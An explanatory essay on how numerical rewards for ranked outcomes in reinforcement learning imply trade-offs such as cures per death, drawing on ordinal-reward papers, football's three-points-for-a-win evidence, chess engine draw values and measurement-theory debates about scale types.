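# How numerical rewards trade off ordered outcomes, and what ordinal objectives change

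## Ordered outcomes, rewards and averages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score. The score is made up of rewards, which are numbers the program receives during a task or at its end. Some tasks already have suitable numbers, such as profits in finance. In many others, the designer has to choose the numbers knowing only the order of the outcomes, for example that a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss, but not by how much. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes depend on chance, because learning programs usually compare actions by their average reward, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

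*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) illustrates the problem with a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Hardly anyone would dispute that order, but it doesn't determine how many patients the treatment must heal for every patient it kills before it counts as better than no treatment. To train a program on this task in the usual way, someone must put a number on each outcome, and any choice of numbers fixes that ratio.

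The example is deliberately simple, but it has real counterparts. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* covers reinforcement learning for radiotherapy schedules and chemotherapy doses, much of it tested on simulated patients. It describes reinforcement learning as less mature in clinical oncology than other kinds of machine learning.

### From outcomes to expected reward

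Healthy, unchanged and dead are *ordered outcomes*, a finite set of outcomes ranked from worst to best, with no information about the size of the gaps. A *reward scheme* assigns one number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a treatment heals 70 patients in 100, leaves 10 as they were and kills 20. Such a probability distribution over outcomes is a *lottery*. Withholding treatment is a lottery too, if a dull one, since every patient then stays unchanged for certain. Now take the reward scheme healthy = 1, unchanged = 0, dead = −1. The *expected reward* of a lottery is its average reward: multiply the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability and add up the results. For the treatment this gives

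0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.5,

against 0 for no treatment. A program that maximises expected reward will treat.

Changing only the reward for death, from −1 to −10, lowers the treatment's expected reward to 0.7 − 2 = −1.3, so the same program now leaves everyone untreated. The medical facts and the order of the outcomes are unchanged, but it now takes ten cures to make up for a death instead of one. The treatment produces three and a half cures per death, which is enough under the original rewards but not under the new ones.

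The choice of numbers matters only when there are three or more levels of outcome. If a patient can only be cured or not cured, every reward scheme that ranks a cure higher favours the treatment with the better chance of a cure. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) proves a version of this for tasks that involve many decisions. It shows that if every reward is either zero or one other value, replacing that value with another of the same sign does not change the best course of action.

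Most tasks involve many decisions, and the standard model for them is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward attached to states or actions. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state and the expected reward, without the earlier history (McGill University course notes, 2026). In a model of chemotherapy, the state might be the tumour's size and the patient's condition, and the action might be this month's dose.

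A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the program does in each state. Given a starting state, the policy determines the probability of every possible course of events, and so of every final outcome. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery. The program adds up the rewards along each course of events, often giving later rewards less weight, and searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Sutton and Barto (2018) say in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal (wording reproduced in *The Agent-Environment Interface*, 2021, a set of notes on the book).

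Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point out that this procedure makes two simplifications. It replaces each course of events with a number, and then replaces the distribution of those numbers with its mean. If every action had only one possible outcome, any numbers in the right order would pick out the same best outcome. When outcomes are uncertain and the numbers are averaged, the distances between them also matter.

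### Order and distance

Distances between values are meaningful on some scales but not on others. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, and a day split evenly between 10 and 30 degrees has an average of 20. Finishing places in a race give only the order. The winner may have been ahead by a minute or a tenth of a second, and the list of places is the same either way.

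Fürnkranz and colleagues note that for robot football players, a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but the differences are hard to express in numbers. They also cite the symbols chess annotators use to mark moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Similar symbols rate positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. A reader can learn from these symbols which of two positions is better for White, but not what share of games White would win from either.

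A program can make limited use of ranked outcomes like these. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which adapts standard learning algorithms to ranked rewards, explains that such rewards can be ordered and compared directly, but the size of the difference between them is unavailable. They also can't be added or averaged, so "healthy" and "dead" have no average. Scoring healthy as 1, unchanged as 0 and dead as −1 makes averaging possible, but it also makes half the patients healthy and half dead exactly as good as everyone unchanged, which the ranking does not imply.

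Without an average, there is no obvious definition of the best action, and Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that the field has no consensus on one for ordinal rewards. Several *ordinal criteria*, which are rules that rank lotteries using only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities, could replace the average, but they can rank the same lotteries differently.

### Two meanings of scalarisation

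*Scalarisation* means replacing something more complicated with a single number (a scalar) to maximise. The word covers two operations that are easy to confuse.

A numerical reward can combine several objectives. A radiotherapist has the conflicting aims of killing cancer cells, sparing healthy ones and keeping the dose low. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling* uses a reward that counts the cancer cells killed, then subtracts five times the number of healthy cells killed and a further term for the dose. Each term already measures a quantity with its own units, and the weights set how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning often decline to fix such weights in advance. They keep the objectives separate and look for policies that no other policy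 improves on in every objective at once.

The other operation assigns numbers to the ranks of a single ordering. A patient ends up either healthy, unchanged or dead, and everybody agrees which is better, so there are no conflicting objectives to weight. The ranking gives only the order of these outcomes, so the designer has to invent the distances between them.

A single reward formula can both combine objectives and rank outcomes. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns drug treatment for a blood disease, combines objectives by scoring each of three blood measurements with a sum of terms weighted 10, 7 and 5. It also sets the reward to 0, the lowest possible value, whenever the patient's blood counts fall to a dangerous level. That zero represents the worst-ranked outcome, and its distance from the other rewards determines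 how strongly the program avoids severe toxicity.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) also lists the two as separate difficulties of reward design. One is multi-objective trade-offs, where the weights are unknown. The other is "infinite rewards", which concerns events such as a patient's death that a designer may want to avoid whatever else is sacrificed. An infinitely negative reward breaks the usual algorithms because any policy with the slightest chance of a death would have an expected reward of minus infinity, so a risk of one in a million would score the same as a risk of one in two. Designers therefore pick some finite number, a choice Wirth and colleagues call arbitrary. From here on, scalarisation means this assignment of numbers to the ranks of one ordering.

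### The concern in reinforcement learning

Qualitative versions of the Markov decision process existed by the end of the 1990s, but the early ones also replaced probabilities with a coarser measure of what is possible. Weng, then at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, observed that probabilities are often easier to specify than rewards. One can estimate probabilities from experiments and statistics, but it is unclear why a reward should have one value rather than another. He knew of no earlier model that kept ordinary probabilities and made only the rewards ordinal, so he proposed one.

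Weng motivated his work with a small example in which changing the sizes of the rewards, but not their order, reverses the best policy. In the main state, a program can take a safe action, which earns a small reward and leaves it where it is, or a bold action, which earns a big reward but moves it to another state half the time. There it earns nothing for one step and then returns. Each step into the future halves the value of a reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for big, small and nothing, always choosing the bold action is worth 3.2 and always choosing the safe one is worth 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the bold action is worth 16 and the safe one 18. Weng's remedy was to judge a policy by how often it does better than a chosen reference point.

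Fürnkranz and colleagues found a less artificial case a year later. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, had used reinforcement learning to find treatment regimens for individual patients and set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues called this "a rather arbitrary number". They added that the whole reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and that Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed how strongly these influenced the results.

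In their alternative, a course of treatment that the patient survives ranks above one that the patient does not survive. Between two courses that the patient survives, one is at least as good as the other only if it is no worse on both toxicity and tumour size. On 200 simulated patients, the policy they learned from such comparisons had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of four constant doses. This is decent evidence that a program can learn a sensible policy without a number for death, but the experiment did not compare this policy with the one obtained with −60, so it does not show an improvement over that policy.

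The same circle of researchers then applied the idea to game playing, where the dominant technique was Monte Carlo tree search. In this technique, the program simulates many continuations from the current position and averages their results to choose a move. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the averages with comparisons between pairs of simulations, partly because people are better at picking the better of two positions than at scoring either one exactly. On a sliding-tile puzzle, their method performed about as well as the numerical one.

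A year later, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) argued in the first version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* that even the customary values of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss are arbitrary. They added that practitioners often set the loss to −0.5 to encourage learning, which can change what the program does. Their running example is a video game in which a character must jump over deadly gaps to reach a goal. A successful jump brings progress and a failed one brings death, while standing still is safe but brings no progress. A few deaths among the simulations can pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, so the program stays put. Other researchers had already called this behavior cowardly. The ordinal version jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse. The 2021 version of the paper added the treatment example.

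A related approach, preference-based reinforcement learning, also drops the ranking and asks people only which of two behaviours they prefer. Wirth and colleagues note that a ranking of outcomes always yields such pairwise preferences, but that the grades cannot be recovered from the preferences alone. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) report in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that this approach has drawn growing attention.

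### Two claims

The case for ordinal rewards rests on two claims, both of which Joppen and Fürnkranz make in discussing the treatment example. The first is that numerical rewards impose a trade-off between the best and worst outcomes that nobody may have intended. The arithmetic above supports part of this, because every choice of numbers for healthy, unchanged and dead implied some number of cures per death. Whether the designer intended that number will vary from case to case. The second claim is that numerical rewards for ranked outcomes are "necessarily biased". This is a stronger claim, because a bias is a departure from some correct value and a bare ranking does not obviously supply one.

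The other claim, that an ordinal objective avoids the trade-off, is not true of every ordinal algorithm. Joppen and Fürnkranz write that one can rank healthy above unchanged above dead "without an implicit trade-off", and they offer an algorithm for the treatment problem that puts avoiding deaths ahead of everything else. But the same paper contains a simpler ordinal algorithm, which picks whichever option more often gives the better result. They acknowledge that it would choose a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills the other 49%, so it trades deaths for cures even though nobody assigned a number to death.

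## Win, draw and loss: the trade-off contained in three numbers

In the treatment example, scoring death at −10 meant that ten cures made up for one death. Any three numbers for a best, a middle and a worst outcome imply a ratio of this kind, which is easy to calculate. Games are a useful example because everyone knows the order of win, draw and loss, and sports leagues publish the points they award for each. Football also changed its points within living memory, so there is some evidence of what such a change does.

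### The break-even probability

Suppose a football team is level near the end of a match. It can play out the draw, or it can attack so recklessly that one side or the other is bound to score. Write u(win), u(draw) and u(loss) for the numbers attached to the three results, and p for the chance that the attack ends in a win. The expected reward from attacking is

p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss).

Attacking is exactly as good as the draw when this equals u(draw). Solving for p gives the *break-even probability*:

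p* = (u(draw) − u(loss)) / (u(win) − u(loss)).

The formula gives the draw's position on the scale from loss to win. If the draw is halfway up, p* is 1/2, and if it is a third of the way up, p* is 1/3. A team that maximises expected reward attacks when its chance of winning the gamble is above p* and settles for the draw when it is below.

Football leagues used to award 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, which made p* equal to 1/2. They now award 3, 1 and 0, which lowers p* to 1/3. A team with a 40% chance of winning the gamble averages 0.8 points by attacking under the old rule and 1.2 under the new one. Holding on for the draw earns 1 point under both, so the team should attack only under the new rule.

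Most attacks are less dramatic and leave the score as it was. For these it is easier to use the *exchange rate*:

p* / (1 − p*) = (u(draw) − u(loss)) / (u(win) − u(draw)).

The points for a win, a draw and a loss determine how many draws must become wins to offset one draw that becomes a loss. With 2/1/0 the number is one. With 3/1/0 it is a half, so one extra win makes up for two extra losses. Suppose that in 100 level matches, attacking turns 10 draws into wins and 15 into losses and leaves the other 75 as draws. The team then averages 0.95 points a match under 2/1/0 and 1.05 under 3/1/0, compared with 1 under either rule if it plays safe and draws every match.

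| Best / middle / worst | Where the numbers occur | Break-even probability | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / −1 | Customary in game-playing programs | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 / 1 / 0 | Football before the change | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 / ½ / 0 | Chess | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 / 1 / 0 | Football today | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 / 0 / −0.5 | Some game-playing programs | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 / 0 / −10 | The treatment example, with death at −10 | 10/11 | 10 |

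Moving the middle number towards the worst one brings p* closer to 0, and moving it towards the best brings p* closer to 1. As long as the three numbers are different and in the right order, p* never reaches 0 or 1. A program that maximises expected reward will therefore give up the middle outcome and risk the worst if the best outcome is likely enough, even when it isn't certain. A larger penalty for death raises the chance required, but no finite penalty raises it to 1.

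### Changes to the numbers that alter nothing

Several rows of the table have different rewards but the same break-even probability. For example, subtracting 1 from each of football's 3, 1 and 0 and halving the results gives 1, 0 and −0.5, the rewards with the reduced penalty for losing that Joppen and Fürnkranz mention. Changing the reward for a loss from −1 to −0.5 lowers the break-even probability from 1/2 to 1/3. A program that maximises the new reward will give up a safe draw for a gamble with an estimated 40% chance of winning and 60% chance of losing.

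A *positive affine transformation* multiplies all the numbers by the same positive constant, adds the same constant to each, or does both, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It never changes p*, because the added constant cancels within each difference in the formula and the multiplier cancels between the top and bottom. Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, proved the same for tasks with many decisions, except that adding a constant can matter if the task has an end state in which the program takes no further action.

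A designer can therefore always set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 without changing any decision. With n outcomes, that leaves n − 2 numbers to choose: none for two outcomes, one for three outcomes, and three for a five-grade scale. For win, draw and loss, setting u(win) = 1 and u(loss) = 0 reduces the formula to p* = u(draw), so the remaining number is the break-even probability. Choosing a number for the draw therefore means choosing how much risk of a loss to accept for a chance of a win.

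Weng warns designers to set the values carefully when a problem needs more than three different rewards, but his own result implies that the warning should also apply when there are exactly three.

Other changes that keep the order do alter decisions. Squaring 2, 1 and 0 gives 4, 1 and 0, which lowers the break-even probability from 1/2 to 1/4.

### When the spacing matters

The spacing has no effect if there are only two outcomes, or if the program knows for certain which outcome each action will bring. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so a program that could follow every line of play to the end would know whether each move wins, draws or loses against the best replies. The game is far too large for that, so Monte Carlo tree search averages over a sample of continuations, which makes the spacing matter.

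Joppen and Fürnkranz give an example with two actions, each simulated three times. The first scores 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and the second scores 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The program chooses the first because its single high score raises its average to 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the second. If the designer had used 0.5 for the best result instead of 1, it would still be the highest of the six scores, but the first action's average would drop to about 0.23 and the program would choose the second.

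The same thing happens when a designer averages over cases, even if no individual outcome is random. A hospital may use one rule to decide who receives a drug, and each patient's biology may already determine whether the drug will cure or kill them. If the hospital judges the rule by its average score over all patients, the numbers it gives to cure, no change and death determine how many deaths it will accept.

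A designer can also change how much risk a program takes without changing the rewards. To make tree search less cautious, Jacobsen, Greve and Togelius (2014) proposed scoring an action by a mixture of its average and best results. Joppen and Fürnkranz object that this can favor an action that usually kills the character, because the character once survived it with a good score. Like the rewards, the weight on the best result is a number that someone has to choose, and it affects how much risk the program takes.

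### How chess engines value draws

Chess players receive 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, so two draws are worth as much as a win and a loss. Some chess engines, Leela Chess Zero among them, estimate separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each position. The usual way to combine them is the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. A position that is certain to be drawn has an expected score of 0.5, and so does one that each side has a 50% chance of winning, so a reader needs the three separate probabilities to tell them apart.

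Many engines have also had a setting called contempt. In its simplest form, contempt makes the engine value a draw slightly below an even position, so that it avoids draws against weaker opponents. A negative setting makes it seek draws, which is useful against stronger opponents.

Suppose an engine values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and must choose between two moves. The quiet move gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 60% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing. For the sharp move, the chances are 50%, 15% and 35%. If a draw is worth ½, the quiet move scores 0.6 and the sharp one 0.575, so the engine chooses the quiet move. If contempt lowers the value of a draw to 0.4, the scores become 0.54 and 0.56, and it chooses the sharp move. The preference changes when the draw's value falls below about 0.44. On this scale, the value of a draw is also the engine's break-even probability, the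 chance of winning at which a gamble between a win and a loss is worth the same as a certain draw.

A user might lower the value of a draw for either of two reasons. A player who needs to win the last round of a tournament values a draw less than usual, and the changed number represents that preference. A player facing a weak opponent may value draws as before but expect the opponent to make mistakes in positions that strong players would draw. In that case the engine's probabilities are too pessimistic, and lowering the value of a draw is a crude way to correct them. Some versions of contempt adjust the probabilities directly, which fits the second reason better.

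### Three points for a win

England's Football League began awarding three points for a win in 1981. *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives* (Haugen and Heen, 2018) explains that attendances had been falling since the 1950s and that the League blamed dull play. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, adopted the rule for the 1994 World Cup, and most other major leagues switched around the same time. *Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on sports competitions, reports that almost all football leagues now use 3/1/0. North America's National Hockey League kept 2/1/0 until 1998/99.

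The League wanted teams to take more risks, and the break-even calculation supports its reasoning for teams that are level. A team that breaks the tie now gains two points instead of one, while a team that concedes still loses one. But a team leading by a goal now loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equaliser, so it has more reason to defend. Brocas and Carrillo (2004) showed in a theoretical model that teams may also defend more early in a match and save their attack for the end, when the opponent has little time to reply.

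Researchers have mostly measured the share of draws and the number of goals. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (Moschini, 2010) has the widest data set, covering 35 countries and 30 years. Moschini found a statistically significant increase in goals and a significant fall in draws. The results varied a good deal between countries, however, and goals fell significantly in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

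Germany has been studied most closely, and the findings there depend on the method. Dilger and Geyer's *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?* (2009) compared league matches with German cup matches. The cup is a knockout competition without league points, so the rule should not affect it. A change seen only in the league is therefore more likely to be due to the rule. The results supported the prediction of fewer draws and more narrow wins in the league.

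Lee and Parinduri (2013), in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, doubted that the cup was a fair comparison. The shares of draws in the two competitions were already diverging before 1995, and league draws did not fall immediately after the change. Lee and Parinduri instead looked for a sudden jump between the 1994/95 and 1995/96 seasons. Using 9,560 matches from 31 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, they fitted a smooth curve to the long-run trend and measured the gap in it at the rule change.

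The share of matches with a winner rose by about one percentage point. Goals per match rose by 0.02 in the first half and 0.12 in the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the rule may still have had an effect. The standard errors (the usual measure of uncertainty) for goals were larger than the estimates themselves, so an increase large enough to satisfy FIFA could have gone undetected.

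Lee and Parinduri found that teams losing at half-time scored 0.12 more goals in the second half, which is one extra goal every eight or nine matches. That makes sense, since coming back to win now brings three points instead of two. But they tested more than a dozen outcomes, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

Evidence from elsewhere is more consistent on draws than on goals:

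- Dilger and Froböse (2018), in *Effects of the Three-Point Rule in German Amateur Football*, found significantly fewer draws and more goals in amateur leagues in Westphalia.
- *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997, found fewer draws but no more goals. Teams that had relied most on drawing changed most, and attacked more in away matches.
- Ghilagaber and Munezero, whose work Stockholm University summarises, also found significantly fewer draws without more attacking football.
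- Sharma (2025) built an artificial comparison group for England and found no significant effect on goals, according to the literature review by Csató and Winkelmann (2025), in *Encouraging offensive play*.

Haugen and Heen calculate that 27% of matches in the top English division ended in a draw between 1946 and 1981, and the same share afterwards. So much else changed in English football over those decades that this simple comparison is weak evidence either way.

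On balance, the rule probably did reduce draws in many places, by a modest amount. The case that it produced more goals is weaker.

### More to gain, more to protect

How teams play once they are ahead may be part of the explanation. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) studied Spanish football, using the same teams' behaviour in a competition with unchanged incentives as the comparison. After the rule change, teams tried harder to attack, but they also used substantially more foul play to stop their opponents, and overall scoring did not change. Teams in the lead played more conservatively. Csató and Winkelmann add that these teams fielded more defenders, which reduced both their opponents' attempts and their own chance of another goal.

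del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, looked at a more serious kind of foul play in the same country. They counted players sent off in the last season of two points for a win, 1994/95, and the first season of three points, 1995/96. Using neighbouring seasons kept most of the players the same and avoided a later rule change that made tackles from behind a sending-off offence.

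Sendings-off rose from 0.07 to 0.13 a match for teams that were ahead and from 0.12 to 0.16 for teams that were level, but fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for teams that were behind. After adjusting for factors such as the time in the match, the referee and local rivalries, del Corral and colleagues still found more sendings-off among teams that were ahead and fewer among teams that were behind. These two changes offset each other, so the total did not change significantly.

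The pattern is consistent with leading teams having more to protect, but the findings are less certain than the study's statistics suggest. The significance calculation allows matches within a season to be related and treats only the two seasons as independent. With so few independent units, such calculations can badly understate the uncertainty. Any other difference between the seasons could also have contributed to the pattern.

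Haugen and Heen worry about a different response. Two evenly matched teams that meet twice in a season could agree to win one match each. Each team would get two points under the old rule, the same as from two draws, but three under the new one. If the teams played honestly and every result were equally likely, each would expect about 2.67 points from the two matches under the new rule, so the agreement is slightly better than honest play and much better than drawing twice.

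Haugen and Heen looked for signs of collusion in 25 European leagues. Evenly matched teams ought to draw more often, so leagues with more equal teams should have more draws. They found no such relationship, and they regard its absence as circumstantial evidence consistent with collusion, not proof of it. Even as circumstantial evidence it is rather weak, since differences in playing style between leagues could hide the relationship just as well.

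### Points and what teams want

Most teams value points only as a way to win the title, avoid relegation or qualify for the next round. The break-even probability calculated from points describes a team's real choice only if every point is equally useful to it. A team that needs one point from its last match to qualify has no reason to gamble for three.

Europe's Champions League is a recent example. Until 2023/24, its first stage had groups of four, and the top two teams in each group advanced. Since 2024/25, all 36 teams have been in one table, although each plays only eight matches. The top eight advance directly and the next sixteen enter a play-off. A win still earns three points, but Csató and Winkelmann report that the share of draws fell from an average of 23% over 21 seasons to 15% in the first two seasons of the new format.

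To see whether incentives could explain the drop in draws, Csató and Winkelmann simulated 125 sets of teams and fixtures in each format, running each set 10,000 times. Starting from 0–0, they calculated how much scoring a goal would raise a team's chance of finishing above the important cutoffs in the table, and how much conceding one would lower it. The new format gave teams a stronger incentive to attack. About half the difference came from the change in qualifying places and half from the single table. They acknowledge that two seasons are too few for a reliable statistical test, and their simulation measures teams' incentives, which may not be why draws became rarer.

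A change in points can also leave results unchanged. *Consumer Perceptions Matter* examines an unusual points system that English football tried briefly, possibly to reduce home advantage. The system had no effect on match results, though attendances fell.

Researchers have also tried to infer the right number of points from match results. *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) looks for the scoring rule that best fits the observed pattern of wins and draws. For matches played under 2/1/0, the best fit was 1/0/0, in which a draw is worth nothing. For matches played under 3/1/0, it was 5/1/0, which has a break-even probability of 1/5. But the points on offer affect how teams play, and so affect the results used to choose the points. The paper concludes that results under a single rule can't settle what the rule should be. It recommends changing the points in small steps and checking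 the new results after each step.

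## Are numbers assigned to an order biased? The argument from measurement theory

Any three numbers for a best, a middle and a worst outcome fix a break-even probability, but that alone does not make the numbers wrong. Joppen and Fürnkranz further claim that a designer who knows only the order of the outcomes cannot create unbiased numerical rewards. To support this, they cite a paper on emotions that takes its classification of data from the American psychologist S. S. Stevens. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about that classification since the 1940s, and many of their arguments apply to rewards.

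### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone can measure human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems. The committee debated for seven years and ended in disagreement, mainly over what "measurement" means. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed sorting scales by how much one can change their numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

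| Scale | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact | A statistic it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any relabelling that gives different things different numbers | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Mean |
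| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

Each scale also supports the statistics in the rows above it. Stevens's test for a statistic is whether it still holds after the changes in the third column. If a doctor lines up five patients from sickest to healthiest, the middle patient stays in the middle when the doctor renumbers the grades but keeps their order. A patient whose grade equals the group's mean will often no longer be at the mean after the renumbering.

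A designer who knows only the order of the outcomes has an ordinal scale. A program that maximises expected reward needs an interval scale, because only positive affine transformations of the rewards are sure to leave its decisions unchanged.

Stevens observed that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal. He considered averaging them strictly improper, but he saw that it often led to fruitful results and did not want to ban it. He advised caution, because such a mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

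### Statements that survive rescaling

Measurement theorists extended Stevens's test from statistics to statements. In their technical sense, a statement is *meaningful* only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. "The temperature rose more today than yesterday" is meaningful in this sense, but "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius become 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

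Suppose some patients will certainly stay ill without treatment, and policy B gives them a treatment that cures 60% and kills 40%. With rewards of 1 for a cure, 0 for staying ill and −1 for death, B has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0 for not treating them. If the reward for death is −2 instead, B's expected reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Both sets of rewards preserve the order of the outcomes, but "B has the higher expected reward" is true only under the first, so the statement is not meaningful for ordinal outcomes. By contrast, "B cures more patients than it kills" is true whatever rewards we assign.

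A statement that fails this test need not be nonsense, despite the label. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) points out that mathematicians often borrow ordinary words for narrow concepts. A "significant" result, for example, need not be important.

### Football numbers and raffle tickets

The best-known objection to Stevens is a comic story published in 1953 by Frederic Lord, an expert on educational testing. Lord had already tried to dispel what he called a popular "libel" on most statistical work with test scores in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952). In the story, a professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine and is accused of selling the freshmen unusually low ones. He consults a statistician, who finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.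 The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", a line quoted in an early reply to Lord, *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*.

The statistician's method is sound. For a random batch of 1,600 numbers, the standard error of the mean is 16/√1600 = 0.4, so a mean four points too low would be ten standard errors below the expected value. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is at most 1 in 100. The freshmen could reasonably conclude that the machine had not given them a random selection.

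In Lord's story, the freshmen complain about the numerals themselves, and nobody draws a conclusion about how well the freshmen play football. A team's average in a league table also has a plain meaning, because the league adds up the points. The expected reward of 0.2 for policy B is correct arithmetic too, but Lord's story does not justify a doctor in inferring from it that B is better for patients, because that is a claim about the outcomes the numerals stand for.

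Velleman and Wilkinson argue more broadly that the type of scale depends on the question the numbers are used to answer. At a reception they attended, guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and number 126 won. One guest checked whether the winning number was hers, using it as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. One of the two statisticians, who held number 56, used only the order to see that he had arrived too early to win.

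Velleman and Wilkinson's main argument against choosing statistics by scale type is that it does not work in practice. Researchers have learned useful things from averages that Stevens's rules forbid. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite John Tukey's objection that a slightly miscalibrated instrument doesn't produce a true interval scale, yet treating its readings as only a ranking would throw away much of the information in them. Another critic, Louis Guttman, held that analysts need a loss function, which is a rule for how bad each possible error is, rather than permission to use a statistic.

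These objections are persuasive about data analysis but weaker when applied to rewards. An analyst who averages ratings can check the conclusion against new data, but a program trained with death at −1 can achieve an excellent score while killing far too many patients, because the rewards define what counts as a good score. Guttman's advice doesn't help much either, because a loss function for medical treatment would have to specify how bad a death is compared with a missed cure, and the designer doesn't have that number. People can still inspect the finished policy and reject it, but they would be relying on a judgement about deaths and cures that the rewards left out.

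Even on a proper interval scale, the average may not be the right thing to compare. Velleman and Wilkinson cite an example in which duration and speed are both valid measures of the same process but lead to different statistics. Suppose one courier always takes two hours to travel 60 kilometres, and another takes one hour on half the days and four hours on the rest. The first has the better average time, 2 hours against 2.5, but the second has the better average speed, 37.5 kilometres an hour against 30. Joppen and Fürnkranz treat finance as a field with natural numerical rewards, but measuring profit accurately doesn't show that an investor who could be ruined should maximise average profit.

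### The bias argument

Joppen and Fürnkranz do not set out their argument in steps. A reconstruction that fits what they write is:

1. The designer knows only the order of the outcomes.
2. Every reward scheme that respects the order is therefore equally well supported.
3. These schemes can disagree about which policy is best.
4. So a ranking of policies by expected reward contains information that nobody supplied.

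Designers often know something about the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Joppen and Fürnkranz themselves suggest that one might want to treat death as much worse than everything else. If a hospital is sure that one death outweighs two cures, it can rule out a reward of −1 for death, and policy B is worse than no treatment under every scheme that remains. Joppen and Fürnkranz also concede that it is often hard or impossible to tell whether a problem is ordinal by nature, which makes it hard to know when their argument applies.

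But if the designer really has only the order, equal spacing, as in 1/0/−1, is not the only neutral choice. If a cure is worth 1 and death 0, and every value in between is equally likely for staying ill, the average for staying ill is ½, which gives equal spacing. If a cure is worth 1 and staying ill 0, and every value from 0 to −10 is equally likely for death, the average for death is −5. Both calculations spread the uncertainty evenly, but the first implies that one cure offsets a death and the second that it takes five. The order gives no reason to prefer either calculation, so the premise that all the schemes are equally well supported holds.

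A treatment that cures 70% and kills 30% has a higher expected reward than B under every scheme that respects the order. The spacing between the numbers doesn't change the result of that comparison, so a designer could use any of the schemes for it. The argument applies only to comparisons that the order does not settle, such as B against no treatment.

In those cases the choice depends partly on the distances between the rewards, which the ranking does not determine. A designer who sets death at −10 after considering how many cures should offset a death has supplied that missing information, but one who sets it at −1 because that is customary has not. The argument shows that the second designer had no reason for those distances, but more is needed to show that the numbers are biased.

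### Arbitrary numbers and false ones

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs on average from the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is biased because the person standing on it has a true weight. A reward scheme can be biased in this sense only if there is a true exchange rate between deaths and cures to compare it with.

There may be a true exchange rate between cures and deaths. For example, the patients might accept the treatment only if it produced at least ten cures for every death. If a cure is worth +1, the right reward for death is then −10, and −1 is badly wrong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility provides a way to find such numbers from people's choices between gambles. A designer who knows only the order can't tell which rewards are right, but if a true exchange rate exists, some rewards match it, so numerical rewards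 are not necessarily biased.

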